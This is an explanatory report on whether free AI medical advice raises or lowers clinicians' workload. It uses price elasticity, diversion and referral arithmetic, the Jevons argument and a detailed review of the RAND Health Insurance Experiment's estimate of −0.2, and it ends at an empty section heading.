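# Does cheaper medical advice increase demand for care? Price elasticity, insurance experiments and what they imply for AI and clinicians' workload

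## Medical advice, medical care and what they cost the patient

Health economists have long studied how much more medical care people use when it costs them less. Most of their research concerns insurance, which lowers what a patient pays to see a doctor. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, offer medical advice at any hour, free or nearly so, but don't change the price of a doctor's visit. They could reduce or increase the workload of clinicians (doctors, nurses and others who treat patients).

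For example, a 45-year-old woman who has had tingling in two fingers for a week could wait to see whether it passes. She could describe it to a chatbot tonight and, a minute later, read that a squeezed nerve at the wrist or elbow is a common cause, that it often settles, and that sudden weakness on one side would be an emergency. Or she could book a doctor, wait for the appointment, take a morning off work and have her hand tested. After reading the chatbot's reply, she may drop a visit she had half planned or book one she hadn't considered.

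More than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week, according to an OpenAI analysis reported in Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Only some of those conversations involve a possible doctor's visit, since "wellness" includes diet and exercise. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. That 15% represents roughly 40 million people.

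### Advice and care

In this report, medical advice means answers to questions about what a problem is, whether it needs attention and what to do about it. Medical care means examinations, tests, prescriptions and operations. The two overlap a little, since an examination also yields information, but advice can be given in words alone, whereas care requires someone to carry out a physical procedure or authorise a test or treatment.

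Patients usually buy medical advice and care together in a consultation, and much of what they pay for is the advice. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that information, "in the form of skilled care", is what people buy from most physicians. He also noted that a buyer who knew enough to value the information would already have it. A patient with tingling fingers, for example, cannot tell before a visit whether it will be worth making.

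Diagnosis and treatment are sold together partly because separating them would duplicate work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, treat medicine as a credence good, meaning a good whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Often the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether the expensive remedy was necessary. When one expert can diagnose and treat for less money than two could, the customer tends to stay with whoever made the diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think this describes surgery well but not drugs, since a doctor can prescribe a medicine and a pharmacist can prepare it without much duplication.

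Trust and law also keep medical advice bundled with care. Arrow argues that patients lack the knowledge to decide on treatment, referral or hospital admission, so they delegate those decisions to the physician. Licensing laws bar everyone else from practicing medicine, so physicians spend costly time on tasks that need only a fraction of their training.

A chatbot offers medical advice without medical care. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes generative AI as becoming the first place many people turn before they turn to an expert, so some patients now have advice before they see a doctor. That advice may make the visit unnecessary for a patient who needed only reassurance, but a patient who needs a nerve test still has to go.

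### The full price of a visit

Patients spend both money and time on a consultation. *Demand for Health Care among the Urban Poor* (Acton, 1976) expresses the price of a unit of medical services as *p* + *wt*, where *p* is the money the patient pays out of pocket, *t* is the time the visit takes and *w* is what the patient could earn in an hour. Economists call this total the full price.

Some older American figures give an idea of the sizes. Medical Xpress (2015) reported on a study in which the average visit took 121 minutes: 37 of travel and 84 in the clinic, of which the patient spent 20 with a physician. The researchers valued that time at $43, against $32 paid out of pocket. So the full price was about $75, and more than half of it was time. (Wages and charges have both risen since, so the split matters more than the total.)

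Acton derived from the formula that patients respond to each part of the full price in proportion to its share of the total. With the figures above, cutting the money charge by 10% saves the patient $3.20, or about 4% of the full price, while cutting the time by 10% saves time worth $4.30, or nearly 6%. As the money charge falls towards zero, time makes up a larger share of the full price, and Acton suggested that travel and waiting could replace money as the main check on demand.

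A chatbot removes most of the money price and most of the time. People save time partly because they can use it when clinics are closed. Seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). Patients also face burdens that *p* + *wt* leaves out, such as effort and embarrassment. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 18% of adults used chatbots to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about.

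### What an insured patient pays

The money part of the price is rarely what the service costs to provide. In the United States, an employer's family health plan costs $28,303 a year on average, of which the worker contributes $7,471, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research organisation. The worker pays that contribution whether or not anyone in the family sees a doctor, so the decision about the tingling fingers should depend on the extra charge for this visit, not on the contribution.

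The charge depends on the plan. Some plans set a copayment, a flat fee that averaged $27 for primary care and $45 for a specialist in 2025 (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Others set coinsurance, a percentage of the bill. Many also have a deductible, the amount patients must spend each year before the insurer starts to pay for covered services. Among workers whose plans have a general deductible, the average for a single person is $1,955, according to KFF.

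Suppose a doctor's visit costs $200. The patient pays all $200 if she hasn't yet met a deductible that applies to the visit, $40 under 20% coinsurance, $27 under an average copayment, and nothing in a health service that is free at the point of use. The doctor spends the same 15 minutes in every case. The patient's price can also change during the year as her bills add up, which is why Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2012), in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, warn against speaking of "the" price of care under a typical insurance contract.

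### Measuring the response to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people use divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose a practice's patients make 1,000 visits a year at $50 each. If the practice lowers its charge to $45 and visits rise to 1,020, price has fallen by 10% and use has risen by 2%, so the elasticity is 2 divided by −10, or −0.2. An elasticity near zero means that people hardly respond to price. Economists often quote −0.2 for medical care in general, a figure that comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which assigned American families to more and less generous plans between 1974 and 1981.

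When changes are large, an elasticity calculated from simple percentages depends on the direction of the change. Aron-Dine and colleagues give an invented example in which a patient's coinsurance falls from 20% to 10% and spending rises from $3,000 to $5,000. Spending rises 67% for a 50% price cut, so the elasticity is −1.33. In the reverse direction, the price doubles and spending falls 40%, so the elasticity is −0.4.

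The arc elasticity removes this inconsistency by dividing each change by the sum of the two values. Here the changes are 2,000/8,000 for spending and −10/30 for price, so the elasticity is −0.75 in both directions. The formula also works when one of the prices is zero, whereas an ordinary percentage increase from zero is undefined. However, whenever a price falls to zero, the price term equals −1, whether the service used to cost $5 or $500, so an arc elasticity down to "free" does not reflect the size of the price cut.

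### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is health economists' term for the extra care that people use because insurance lowers the price they pay. Arrow took the term from the insurance literature in 1963, when he noted that widespread insurance increases the demand for medical care. He thought that physicians limited this increase somewhat, because they certify which treatments are necessary. But he called this control far from perfect, since a physician may prescribe more because it is convenient or pleases the patient.

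The term "moral hazard" suggests bad behaviour, and the economist Mark Pauly objected to that in 1968. He attributed the extra use of care to "rational economic behavior", in a passage quoted in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*. The cost of one person's additional visit is shared by everyone who buys the insurance, so that person has little reason to hold back. Pauly therefore argued that insuring people against every medical expense might not be best for them. Arrow conceded the point in a reply printed after Pauly's comment. Economists still usually count moral hazard as a cost of insurance, but Acquatella and Marone (2025) argue in *The Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard* that the freedom to change one's use of care is also part of how insurance protects people.

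Insurance lowers the patient's price by leaving somebody else with the cost, whereas a chatbot's advice can be free mainly because each answer costs so little to produce. Even a silly question therefore wastes very little. Moral hazard returns if the answer leads the woman to book a $200 visit for which she pays $27.

### Substitutes, complements and clinicians' hours

An elasticity such as −0.2 describes how visits respond to the price of visits. A chatbot changes the price of advice, so the relevant measure for clinicians is how visits respond to that price. Advice is a substitute for clinicians' care if people use less care when advice gets cheaper, and a complement if they use more. We can't infer the direction or size of this effect from the insurance figure.

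Calling medical advice a substitute for care or a complement to it describes its total effect across patients. One person may cancel a visit after reading a chatbot's answer while another with a different symptom books one, and the label depends on which response is more common. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese found that some people used AI to prepare for a visit and others skipped one.

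Visits are also an incomplete measure of work. Clinician workload means total clinician hours, which is the number of visits, messages and test results that clinicians handle, multiplied by the time each takes. For example, a doctor who has 20 visits of 15 minutes, 40 messages of 3 minutes and 30 test results of 2 minutes works eight hours. If two patients stay at home because a chatbot's answer satisfied them, and ten others write in to ask whether what they read was right, visits fall by 10% but the doctor still works eight hours. Spending, which much of the insurance research measures, is also a poor guide to workload, because an expensive drug can raise spending a great deal and may add almost no work for clinicians.

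### When waiting rations appointments

Demand is the amount of care patients would use at a given price, but in many places the records show only how many appointments there were. Publicly funded systems often charge patients little or nothing and have a limited number of clinicians, so more people want appointments than can have them. Waits then lengthen until they deter enough people to bring requests into line with the appointments available, as higher prices would elsewhere.

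Suppose a practice has 100 appointments a week and 120 patients who would come if they could be seen promptly. The wait is three weeks, so 20 of them give up or go elsewhere. If a good chatbot becomes available and 15 of the 120 no longer want to come, the practice still fills its 100 appointments. The shorter wait makes a visit less burdensome, so most of the people who used to give up now come in. Demand has fallen by an eighth and patients are better off, but the doctors work the same hours.

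Limited capacity can also hide an increase in demand. If the chatbot's answers prompted 15 more people to seek an appointment, the practice would still record 100 visits, but the queue would be longer. To measure the change in demand, a researcher would need data on requests, waiting times and people who gave up, as well as completed visits.

### Two predictions

The argument that visits would fall starts from Arrow's remark about what patients buy. If they mostly want information, and currently spend two hours to get twenty minutes with a physician, decent free information ought to replace many visits. Most of those who stayed away would be people the doctor would have reassured and sent home. Clinicians could give the time saved to patients who need an examination or treatment. This requires the advice to be good enough to act on, and people to trust it enough to do so.

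Those who expect more visits point to symptoms that people now leave untreated. When seeing a doctor has a full price of about $75, many people put up with a tingling finger. Asking a chatbot costs them almost nothing, so they will ask about symptoms they would have ignored, and some will be told to have them examined. The chatbot cannot test the hand, so its advice creates a need for care that only a clinician can meet. Developers also have reasons to make their chatbots cautious. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in its 2025 guidelines for its models, called for disclaimers directing users to licensed professionals and listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective. Some of the added visits would be worthwhile because they would find disease early, but they would still take up clinicians' time.

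Both arguments can be correct, because the first is about patients who were going to see a doctor anyway and the second is about patients who were not.

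## The arithmetic of workload: when cheaper advice adds visits and when it removes them

Whether free advice adds or removes visits depends partly on how many people would have seen a clinician anyway, and surveys of everyday symptoms give a rough idea of that number. AI can also change clinicians' hours by shortening visits, for example by writing the doctor's notes. This effect needs a separate formula from that of a chatbot on a patient's phone, which changes the number of visits.

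### Advice outside the clinic

Take *N* symptom episodes, such as a week of tingling in two fingers. Without AI, a share *s* of them would lead to a clinician. People ask an AI system about a share *u*. Among those who ask and would otherwise have seen a clinician, the diversion rate *d* is the share who now don't. Among those who ask and would otherwise have stayed away, the added-referral rate *r* is the share who now go. Then

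change in visits = *N* × *u* × [(1 − *s*) × *r* − *s* × *d*]

Suppose people ask the AI about 1,000 episodes, 250 of which would otherwise have led to a visit to a clinician. If the answers lead people to stay at home in 30% of those 250, there are 75 fewer visits. If they also lead people to go in 10% of the other 750, that adds 75 visits, and the clinicians are as busy as before. If the 10% were 6% instead, there would be 30 fewer visits overall, and if it were 14%, there would be 30 more.

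In general, visits rise when *r*/*d* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). In the example, that threshold is one third. Three times as many people were staying at home as were visiting, so the total stays the same if the AI discourages visits three times as readily as it encourages them. The share of people who use AI affects the size of the change but not its direction, if users are like everybody else.

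### How many symptoms reach a doctor

The best-known American figures are counts of people. *The Ecology of Medical Care Revisited* (Green, Fryer and colleagues, 2001) estimated that in an average month 800 of every 1,000 people have symptoms, 327 consider seeking medical care and 217 visit a physician's office. Dividing 217 by 800 gives 27%, close to the quarter in the example. In the original study of this kind, from 1961, 750 of every 1,000 adults reported an illness and 250 consulted a physician, which gives a third.

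These ratios are only rough guides to *s*. Someone who goes for a check-up with no symptoms is among the 217 but not the 800. Someone with a cold, a headache and a sore knee who sees a doctor about the knee counts once in each figure, even though that person saw no doctor about the other two symptoms. Green and colleagues also had to take the figure of 800 from diary studies, some decades old. The number of people seeing doctors has changed little since. Johansen and Richardson (2019), in *The Ecology of Medical Care Before and After the Affordable Care Act*, found that 190 people in 1,000 had contact with a physician, by visit or telephone, in an average month of 2014–15, after a slow decline since 2002.

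Surveys that count symptoms tend to give lower shares. Elnegaard, Pedersen and colleagues (2017), in *What triggers healthcare-seeking behaviour when experiencing a symptom?*, asked nearly 50,000 Danish adults about 44 symptoms over the previous four weeks. Of the 268,772 symptoms they reported, 21.7% had led them to contact their general practitioner (GP). Elliott, McAteer and Hannaford (2011), in *Revisiting the symptom iceberg in today's primary care*, asked 2,474 British adults about 25 symptoms over two weeks. Only 8% of the symptoms had led to a GP consultation, and about 12% had led to contact with any primary care professional, including nurses and pharmacists. The share that led to a GP consultation ranged from 2% for headaches to 27% for unintentional weight loss. Some of these people probably saw a doctor after the two weeks ended.

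A newer British survey, reported by El-Osta, Altalib and colleagues (2026) in *What are the demographic predictors and barriers to self-care engagement*, found a much lower figure: about 2% of respondents with common symptoms consulted a GP in 2024. But they recruited through social media and professional networks, and they warn that their sample doesn't represent the country. They also asked about ten everyday complaints such as sore throats and back pain, whereas Elliott and colleagues included chest pain and blood in the stool. Because of these differences, the two surveys don't show that consultations fell from 8% to 2%.

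The table gives the added-referral rate that would exactly cancel a diversion rate of 30% for different values of *s*.

| Whose symptoms | Share that reach a doctor (*s*) | Added-referral rate that cancels 30% diversion |
|---|---|---|
| British adults, over two weeks | 8% | 2.7% |
| Danish adults, not at all worried by the symptom | 9% | 3.1% |
| Danish adults, all symptoms | 22% | 8.3% |
| Americans, people with any symptom in a month | 27% | 11% |
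| Danish adults, extremely worried by the symptom | 58% | 42% |
| Americans who considered seeking care | 66% | 59% |

For ordinary symptoms, even a small rate of new referrals can outweigh a large reduction in visits among people who would have seen a GP anyway. On the British figures, an AI system that kept three in ten of those people away would still increase total visits if it sent in one in thirty of the people who would not otherwise have gone.

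### Who asks, and about what

The relevant value of *s* is the one for people who ask an AI, who may not be typical. Elnegaard and colleagues found that people contacted a GP for 9.4% of symptoms that didn't worry them at all and 58.3% of those that worried them extremely. In the American data, about two thirds of people who considered seeking care visited a physician's office.

Suppose again that *d* is 30% and *r* is 10%. A thousand questions about symptoms that cause no worry would add a net 62 visits, while a thousand about extremely worrying symptoms would remove 133. So even if its answers never change, a chatbot might reduce visits while people use it mainly when they are already thinking of seeing a doctor, then increase them once people ask about every ache. In reality, *d* and *r* would also differ between the groups, since a very worried person may be harder to reassure. Both kinds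 of use exist, as fewer than half of the American adults in the June 2026 survey who used chatbots for health had used them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

A patient who stays home this week may come in next month if the tingling persists, so a diversion rate measured after a few days will be too high. An added visit may also replace a later one if the doctor finds a disease early.

Clinicians' workload depends on how long visits last as well as how many there are. In the example where 75 visits disappear and 75 appear, suppose each lost visit would have been a ten-minute reassurance and each new one takes twenty minutes because the patient needs examining. Clinicians then work 12.5 more hours, although the number of visits is the same.

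### When clinicians work faster

Now suppose AI helps clinicians with the visits they already have, and the time per visit falls to a fraction *k* of what it was. If the number of visits stayed the same, clinicians' total hours on visits would fall to the same fraction. But faster visits may also be cheaper for patients, who may then make more of them.

Let the patient's full price, meaning money and time together, fall to *k*^*f*, where *f* measures how much of the saving reaches the patient. With *f* = 1 the full price falls in the same proportion as the clinician's time, and with *f* = 0 it doesn't change. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant *e*, the number of visits is multiplied by *k*^(−*f*|*e*|), where |*e*| is the elasticity without its minus sign. Multiplying visits by the time each one takes gives

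new hours ÷ old hours = *k*^(1 − *f*|*e*|)

Suppose visits take half as long and their full price also halves. With an elasticity of −0.2, the usual figure from the RAND experiment, patients make 15% more visits and clinicians' hours fall to 57% of their old level. With an elasticity of −1.5, patients make 2.8 times as many visits and hours rise to 141%. Hours rise only if visits grow by a larger factor than the time per visit shrinks, which requires *f*|*e*| to be greater than 1.

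Pass-through is likely to be small when an insurer or a government pays most of the bill. In the earlier example of the $75 American visit, halving the 20 minutes with the physician saves the patient ten minutes, worth about $3.50, so the full price falls by only 5%. That makes *f* about 0.07, and hours would rise only if the elasticity were stronger than −14. If the patient's $32 charge also halved, *f* would be 0.44, and hours would rise only if the elasticity were stronger than −2.3.

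Clinicians who finish visits sooner can offer earlier appointments, and the shorter wait can bring back some patients. The practice described earlier has 100 appointments a week and 120 patients who would come if they could be seen promptly. If visits took half as long, the doctors could offer 200 appointments in the same hours. All 120 patients would come, and the doctors' hours would fall to 60% of their old level. The doctors would stay as busy as before only if the wait had been putting off another 80 patients.

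### The Jevons argument

People who expect AI to create work for professionals often cite William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 he argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call such extra use a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it exceeds the original saving. Halving the length of visits initially saves 50 of every 100 hours. With full pass-through and an elasticity of −0.2, extra visits add back about 7 of those hours. With an elasticity of −1.5, they add 91 hours, which is more than the original saving, so total hours rise.

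Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, applies the idea to lawyers, accountants and consultants. Apollo's *The Jevons Employment Effect From AI* (2026) argues that AI will make some of their tasks cheaper, which will increase demand and therefore the number of firms and workers. But higher demand doesn't necessarily mean more work. At an elasticity of −0.2, demand in the example grows by 15% while hours of work fall by 43%. Slok's chart of the growing market is labelled as an illustration, and his data on youth unemployment and new businesses cover the whole American economy, so they can't show how demand responds in any one profession.

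Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, asks whether cheaper professional work will serve unmet needs or fewer people will do the existing work with AI. He points out that cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run. Accounting software cut bookkeeping jobs even as accounting as a whole grew.

A large response in demand isn't enough on its own to create more work for people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that the tasks AI takes over must still need human skills alongside them. Otherwise buyers can meet their extra demand with more AI and no more labour. In medicine, a program that writes up consultations still needs someone to hold them, but a chatbot can explain what tingling fingers usually mean without a doctor, however many people ask.

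That distinction matters for the boldest version of the argument in health care, which comes from investors. Rughani, Rhee and Yoo (2026) wrote *Infinite Healthcare* for the venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest in technology companies. They call demand for services that help people stay healthy "practically limitless" and say that the cost and availability of clinicians have always held that demand back. They expect AI to push the cost of information work, such as triage and clinical evaluation, towards zero, while surgery and hands-on treatment stay expensive. Patients could then have unlimited access to the information for a flat fee and pay separately for physical care.

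Rughani and colleagues mostly predict more use of AI, and people could use ten times as much AI care while clinicians worked fewer hours. The effect on clinicians depends on how often the AI sends people for physical care they wouldn't otherwise have had (*r*) and how often it replaces a consultation they would have had (*d*). The investors also hope that early treatment will prevent heart attacks and hospital stays, which would reduce work later, so even by their own account clinicians wouldn't clearly work more hours.

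In Weill Cornell's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?*, the physician Dhruv Khullar cites cataract surgery and joint replacement as operations that became more efficient and then more common. The second formula applies to these operations because a surgeon still does the work. But more operations don't necessarily mean more hours for surgeons. If an operation takes half as long as it used to, surgeons' hours rise only if they do more than twice as many.

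### Cotton, steel and cars

Rising productivity can create or destroy jobs, sometimes within the same industry. In *AI and Jobs* (2018), the economist James Bessen studied American cotton, steel and car making over periods of up to two centuries. During the 19th century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but people consumed 100 times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Later productivity gains helped cut the number of production workers making woven textiles from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though trade also contributed.

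Bessen explains the reversal by a change in the elasticity of demand. In his model, competition forces firms to pass on every saving in labour, so price equals the wage divided by output per worker. Employment then grows with productivity if the elasticity is stronger than −1 and shrinks if it is weaker. This is the formula for clinicians' hours with *f* = 1. His estimates, written without the minus sign, fell as follows:

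| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The reason is that people eventually had most of what they wanted. Bessen's *Automation and jobs* notes that the average adult in the early 19th century had one set of clothing, so cheaper cloth filled a large unmet need. By the middle of the 20th century most people had full closets, so further price cuts sold little extra cloth.

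Medical care's price elasticity of −0.2 is close to the late figures for steel and cars. On that evidence, if clinicians worked faster, fewer clinician hours would be needed. But −0.2 is an average. Some services may still have a large unmet need, and demand for them may be highly elastic, as it was for cotton in 1810. Bessen suggests that demand for health services in general may be highly elastic today, but adds that if AI cut their cost quickly, the elasticity would fall and job growth could reverse.

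He also limits his argument to partial automation. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Where machines replace people completely, demand for the product no longer affects employment. A chatbot that answers a question without a clinician has completely automated that piece of advice, even though the doctor's occupation survives.

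### What happens at a price of zero

The formula for clinicians' hours fails if the price falls to zero, because it gives an infinite number of visits, while health services that charge patients nothing have a finite number. With a constant elasticity of −0.2, cutting the price to a thousandth would multiply visits by about 4, and cutting it to a millionth would multiply them by about 16, with no limit as the price approaches zero.

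Elasticity can change as the price falls to zero. In Bessen's model, people value different uses of a product differently and buy every use worth more to them than its price. At a price of zero, they take every use that has any value to them, which is a finite amount, and the elasticity is also zero.

One of the demand curves he considers, based on the exponential distribution, makes the elasticity proportional to the price. If the elasticity is −0.2 at today's price, making visits free raises their number by 22%. The Jevons result is also weaker under this curve. Starting from an elasticity of −1.5, halving the full price multiplies visits by 2.1, compared with 2.8 under a constant elasticity, so hours rise by 6% instead of 41%. For large price cuts, the paradox requires demand to stay elastic at the lower prices too.

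In practice a visit to a clinic rarely has a full price of zero, because travel and waiting remain.

### Why the elasticity of visits cannot supply *d* and *r*

We can't use the price elasticity of −0.2 to predict what free advice will do. To see why, suppose each patient goes for a visit if it seems worth more than its full price. If the full price is $75, someone who values the visit at $60 stays at home and someone who values it at $100 goes.

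If the full price falls to $50, the first patient also goes, and the second still goes. A price cut can therefore add visits but never remove them. In the example of 1,000 episodes, halving the full price at an elasticity of −0.2 would raise visits from 250 to about 287, and all the added visits would come from people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

Advice leaves the price at $75 but changes what the visit seems to be worth. If a chatbot explains that the tingling usually settles, the second patient may value a visit at only $20 and stay at home. A cut in the price of visits would not have kept that patient at home. If the chatbot warns the first patient that the symptom could mean nerve damage, the visit may seem worth $500. Such a warning may also lead someone who had given no thought to a symptom, and would have ignored a modest price cut, to book an appointment the same day.

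The elasticity is useful here because it depends on how many people are close to indifferent between seeing a clinician and staying at home, and weak advice will mostly affect those people. But we can't tell from it whether the advice will reassure or alarm them, or how strongly they will believe it.

Two towns could therefore have the same elasticity and respond to the same chatbot in opposite ways. Suppose that in both towns 250 of 1,000 symptom episodes lead to a visit, and halving the full price would add 37 more. In one town the visits are mostly for reassurance, so the chatbot diverts 50% of those who would have gone and refers 4% of the others, and visits fall by 95. In the other, many people have been neglecting symptoms that need an examination, so the chatbot diverts 10% and refers 20%, and visits rise by 125. An experiment that varied patient charges would find the same response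 in both towns. Researchers can learn *d* and *r* only by comparing what people do after getting advice with what they would have done without it.

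## The RAND experiment and the estimate of -0.2

The US government paid RAND, a research organisation, to run its health insurance experiment because earlier studies disagreed about how strongly patients respond to price. *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* (Manning, Newhouse and colleagues, 1987) cites elasticity estimates from about −0.1 to −2.1. By the earlier formula, faster visits could increase clinicians' total hours if the elasticity were −2.1, but not if it were −0.1.

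Part of the difficulty was that people choose their own insurance. Someone who expects to be ill has good reason to pick a generous plan, and would use more care than other people even if price made no difference. The RAND researchers avoided this problem by assigning plans at random.

### How the experiment worked

Between 1974 and 1981 the researchers insured about 5,800 people in 2,000 families at six sites, from Seattle to a South Carolina county of 34,000 people. They excluded anyone aged 62 or over, the richest 3% of the families they contacted and a few other groups, such as military families. Each family kept its plan for three or five years. About a third of the families had free care, and others paid 25%, 50% or 95% of their bills. Another group paid 95% for outpatient care but nothing for hospital stays.

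All the plans with charges had a yearly cap. On most of them, a family got free care for the rest of the year once it had paid a set share of its income (5%, 10% or 15%, also chosen at random). No family paid more than $1,000 a year, roughly $4,000 in 2011 dollars.

Families sent their bills to the researchers as they would to an insurer, and the researchers used these claims to measure how much care people used. Each family also received a lump sum, so that nobody would lose money by taking part. The project cost about $295 million in 2011 dollars, and Aron-Dine and colleagues doubt that anyone will pay for another like it. Later American experiments, such as Oregon's lottery for public insurance, gave coverage to people who had none.

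### Fewer visits, at the same cost per visit

The table gives yearly averages per person from the original report. Spending is in 1984 dollars, and the figures leave out dental care and psychotherapy.

| Share of the bill the patient paid, up to the cap | Visits | People using any care | People admitted to hospital | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (free care) | 4.55 | 87% | 10.3% | $749 |
| 25% | 3.33 | 79% | 8.4% | $634 |
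| 50% | 3.03 | 77% | 7.2% | $674 |
| 95% | 2.73 | 68% | 7.9% | $518 |

Spending on the 50% plan looks too high because of one participant, whose bills of $148,000 in a single year raised that plan's average by $106.

People on the 95% plan made 40% fewer visits and spent 31% less than those with free care. When Aron-Dine and colleagues re-analysed the data with dental and mental health care included, they found that spending was 39% lower. The share of people who spent anything in a year was 17 percentage points lower than the 93% among those with free care.

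Patients who had to pay made fewer outpatient visits, but spending per visit was about the same, at about $75 with free care and $74 on the 95% plan. Lin and Sacks (2016) suggest in *Intertemporal Substitution in Health Care Demand* that this is because patients probably decide whether to seek treatment, whereas physicians have more influence on what follows. The number of visits, which matters more for clinicians' workload, fell by more than spending did.

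The researchers found no difference between healthy and sickly people in how they responded to price. They also found no difference between the six sites, although patients waited about four days for a non-urgent appointment in Seattle and 25 days in Fitchburg, Massachusetts.

The evidence on hospital care is weaker. Average hospital spending was 26% lower on the 95% plan than with free care, but the differences across all the plans could easily be due to chance. Fewer adults went into hospital when they had to pay, but children's admissions did not clearly change. The cap probably explains why admissions varied so little among the 25%, 50% and 95% plans. Seventy percent of the people who had hospital care went over their cap, so a stay cost them at most $1,000 whichever of these plans they had.

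Spending on the plan that charged for outpatient visits but not for hospital care was 20% lower than when all care was free, and hospital admissions were slightly lower too. This result is evidence against the offset argument, which holds that cheap early care prevents expensive care later. If the charges had led people to neglect illnesses until they needed a hospital, spending might have been higher than with free care. Manning and colleagues concluded that outpatient and hospital care are, if anything, complements. When people see doctors more often, the doctors may also find more conditions that need hospital treatment.

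### Calculating the elasticity by hand

If spending with free care is 100, spending on the 95% plan is 61, according to the re-analysis. The change in spending divided by the sum of the two values is −39/161, or −0.24. The price rises from 0 to 95, so the same ratio for price is 95/95, or 1. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an arc elasticity of −0.24.

In the original report, spending was 45% higher with free care than on the 95% plan (145 against 100). That gives an elasticity of −45/245, or −0.18. The two results differ mainly because one includes dental and mental health care. For visits, the same calculation gives −1.82/7.28, or −0.25.

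Aron-Dine and colleagues report an arc elasticity of −0.18 between free care and the 25% plan and −0.23 between free care and the 95% plan. The estimates are similar even though the second price cut is nearly four times as large, because the price term is 1 in both.

In the RAND experiment, cutting the share of the bill that patients paid from 95% to 25% raised spending by 15%, and making care free raised it by another 43%. Most of the effect seems to have come from the last part of the price cut, from 25% to zero, though the cap on patients' out-of-pocket spending made the 25% and 95% plans more alike than those percentages imply.

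### Why a capped plan has no single price

Suppose the woman with tingling fingers is on the 95% plan with a $1,000 cap, and in January she considers a $200 visit. She would pay $190, which is what the visit costs her if she has no other medical bills that year.

Now suppose she also needs an operation in June that will take her over the cap. She will pay $1,000 that year whether or not she sees a doctor in January, so the visit adds nothing to her costs. She will treat it as free if she thinks ahead, but as costing $190 if she looks only at the January bill. After the operation, visits are free for the rest of the year whichever way she thinks.

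About a third of the people on capped plans reached their cap in a given year. As a result, patients on the 25% plan paid 16% of total costs on average, and those on the 95% plan paid 31%. In the average share patients paid, the difference between the 95% and 25% plans was about as large as the difference between the 25% plan and free care.

Forecasts vary widely depending on how price is measured. Aron-Dine and colleagues imagined moving people from RAND's 25% plan to a plan that charges 28% of every bill with no cap. The new price is 28 cents per dollar of care, but the old one could be 10, 13 or 17 cents, depending on how one averages over people and over the year. With an elasticity of −0.2, spending would fall by 18%, 14% or 9% respectively. When they calculated elasticities directly from the experiment, using several definitions of price and of elasticity, they got averages from −0.04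 to −0.6.

### How the researchers arrived at −0.2

The published figure comes mainly from *The demand for episodes of treatment in the health insurance experiment* (Keeler and Rolph, 1988). Keeler and Rolph dealt with the cap in several steps, which the re-analysis describes.

The researchers first grouped the bills into episodes of treatment, such as a cold or a hospital stay. A year of routine diabetes care counted as one episode because the patient could foresee it, but a sudden flare-up counted separately. The average cost of an episode hardly differed between plans, so they only had to explain how many episodes people had.

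Next they asked which price people respond to. A patient who thinks ahead should seek more care as the family nears its cap, because later care is then more likely to be free. They found no sign of this and concluded that people respond to the price they face at the time. They therefore used only data from the parts of the year when a family was more than $400 short of its cap, and took the plan's coinsurance rate as the price.

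This gave the following arc elasticities:

| Type of care | Between free care and 25% | Between 25% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Acute outpatient care | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| Care for chronic conditions | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Well care, such as check-ups | −0.14 | −0.43 |
| All outpatient care | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| Hospital care | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| All care | −0.17 | −0.22 |

The familiar −0.2 is a rounded summary of the estimates in this table. It covers all care, weighted by spending, so hospital bills count heavily. At the higher charges, demand for outpatient care responds more strongly, with an elasticity of −0.31.

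Manning and colleagues also estimated the elasticity in two other ways. One, based on a model of consumers' preferences, gave −0.18. The other compared total spending across plans and gave −0.10 between free care and the 25% plan and −0.14 between the 25% and 95% plans. They concluded that the elasticity lies between −0.1 and −0.2.

The −0.14 estimate seems to contain an error. According to its heading, the table uses the average shares that patients paid, which were 16% and 31%. Predicted spending on the two plans was $630 and $534, so the spending term is −96/1,164, or −0.082. Dividing this by 15/47, the price term for the average shares, gives −0.26, which is larger in magnitude than the range the researchers settled on. To get −0.14, one has to divide by 70/120, the price term for the nominal rates of 25% and 95%.

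To apply −0.2 the way Keeler and Rolph estimated it, a forecaster would have to sort patients' bills into episodes and work out the price at the start of each one. *Simulating health expenditures under alternative insurance plans* (1993) describes a computer model RAND built along these lines, in which episodes occur at random through the year at rates that depend on the person and the insurance. Most later users of the estimate have just multiplied it by the change in some average price.

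### People who refused or left, and bills that went missing

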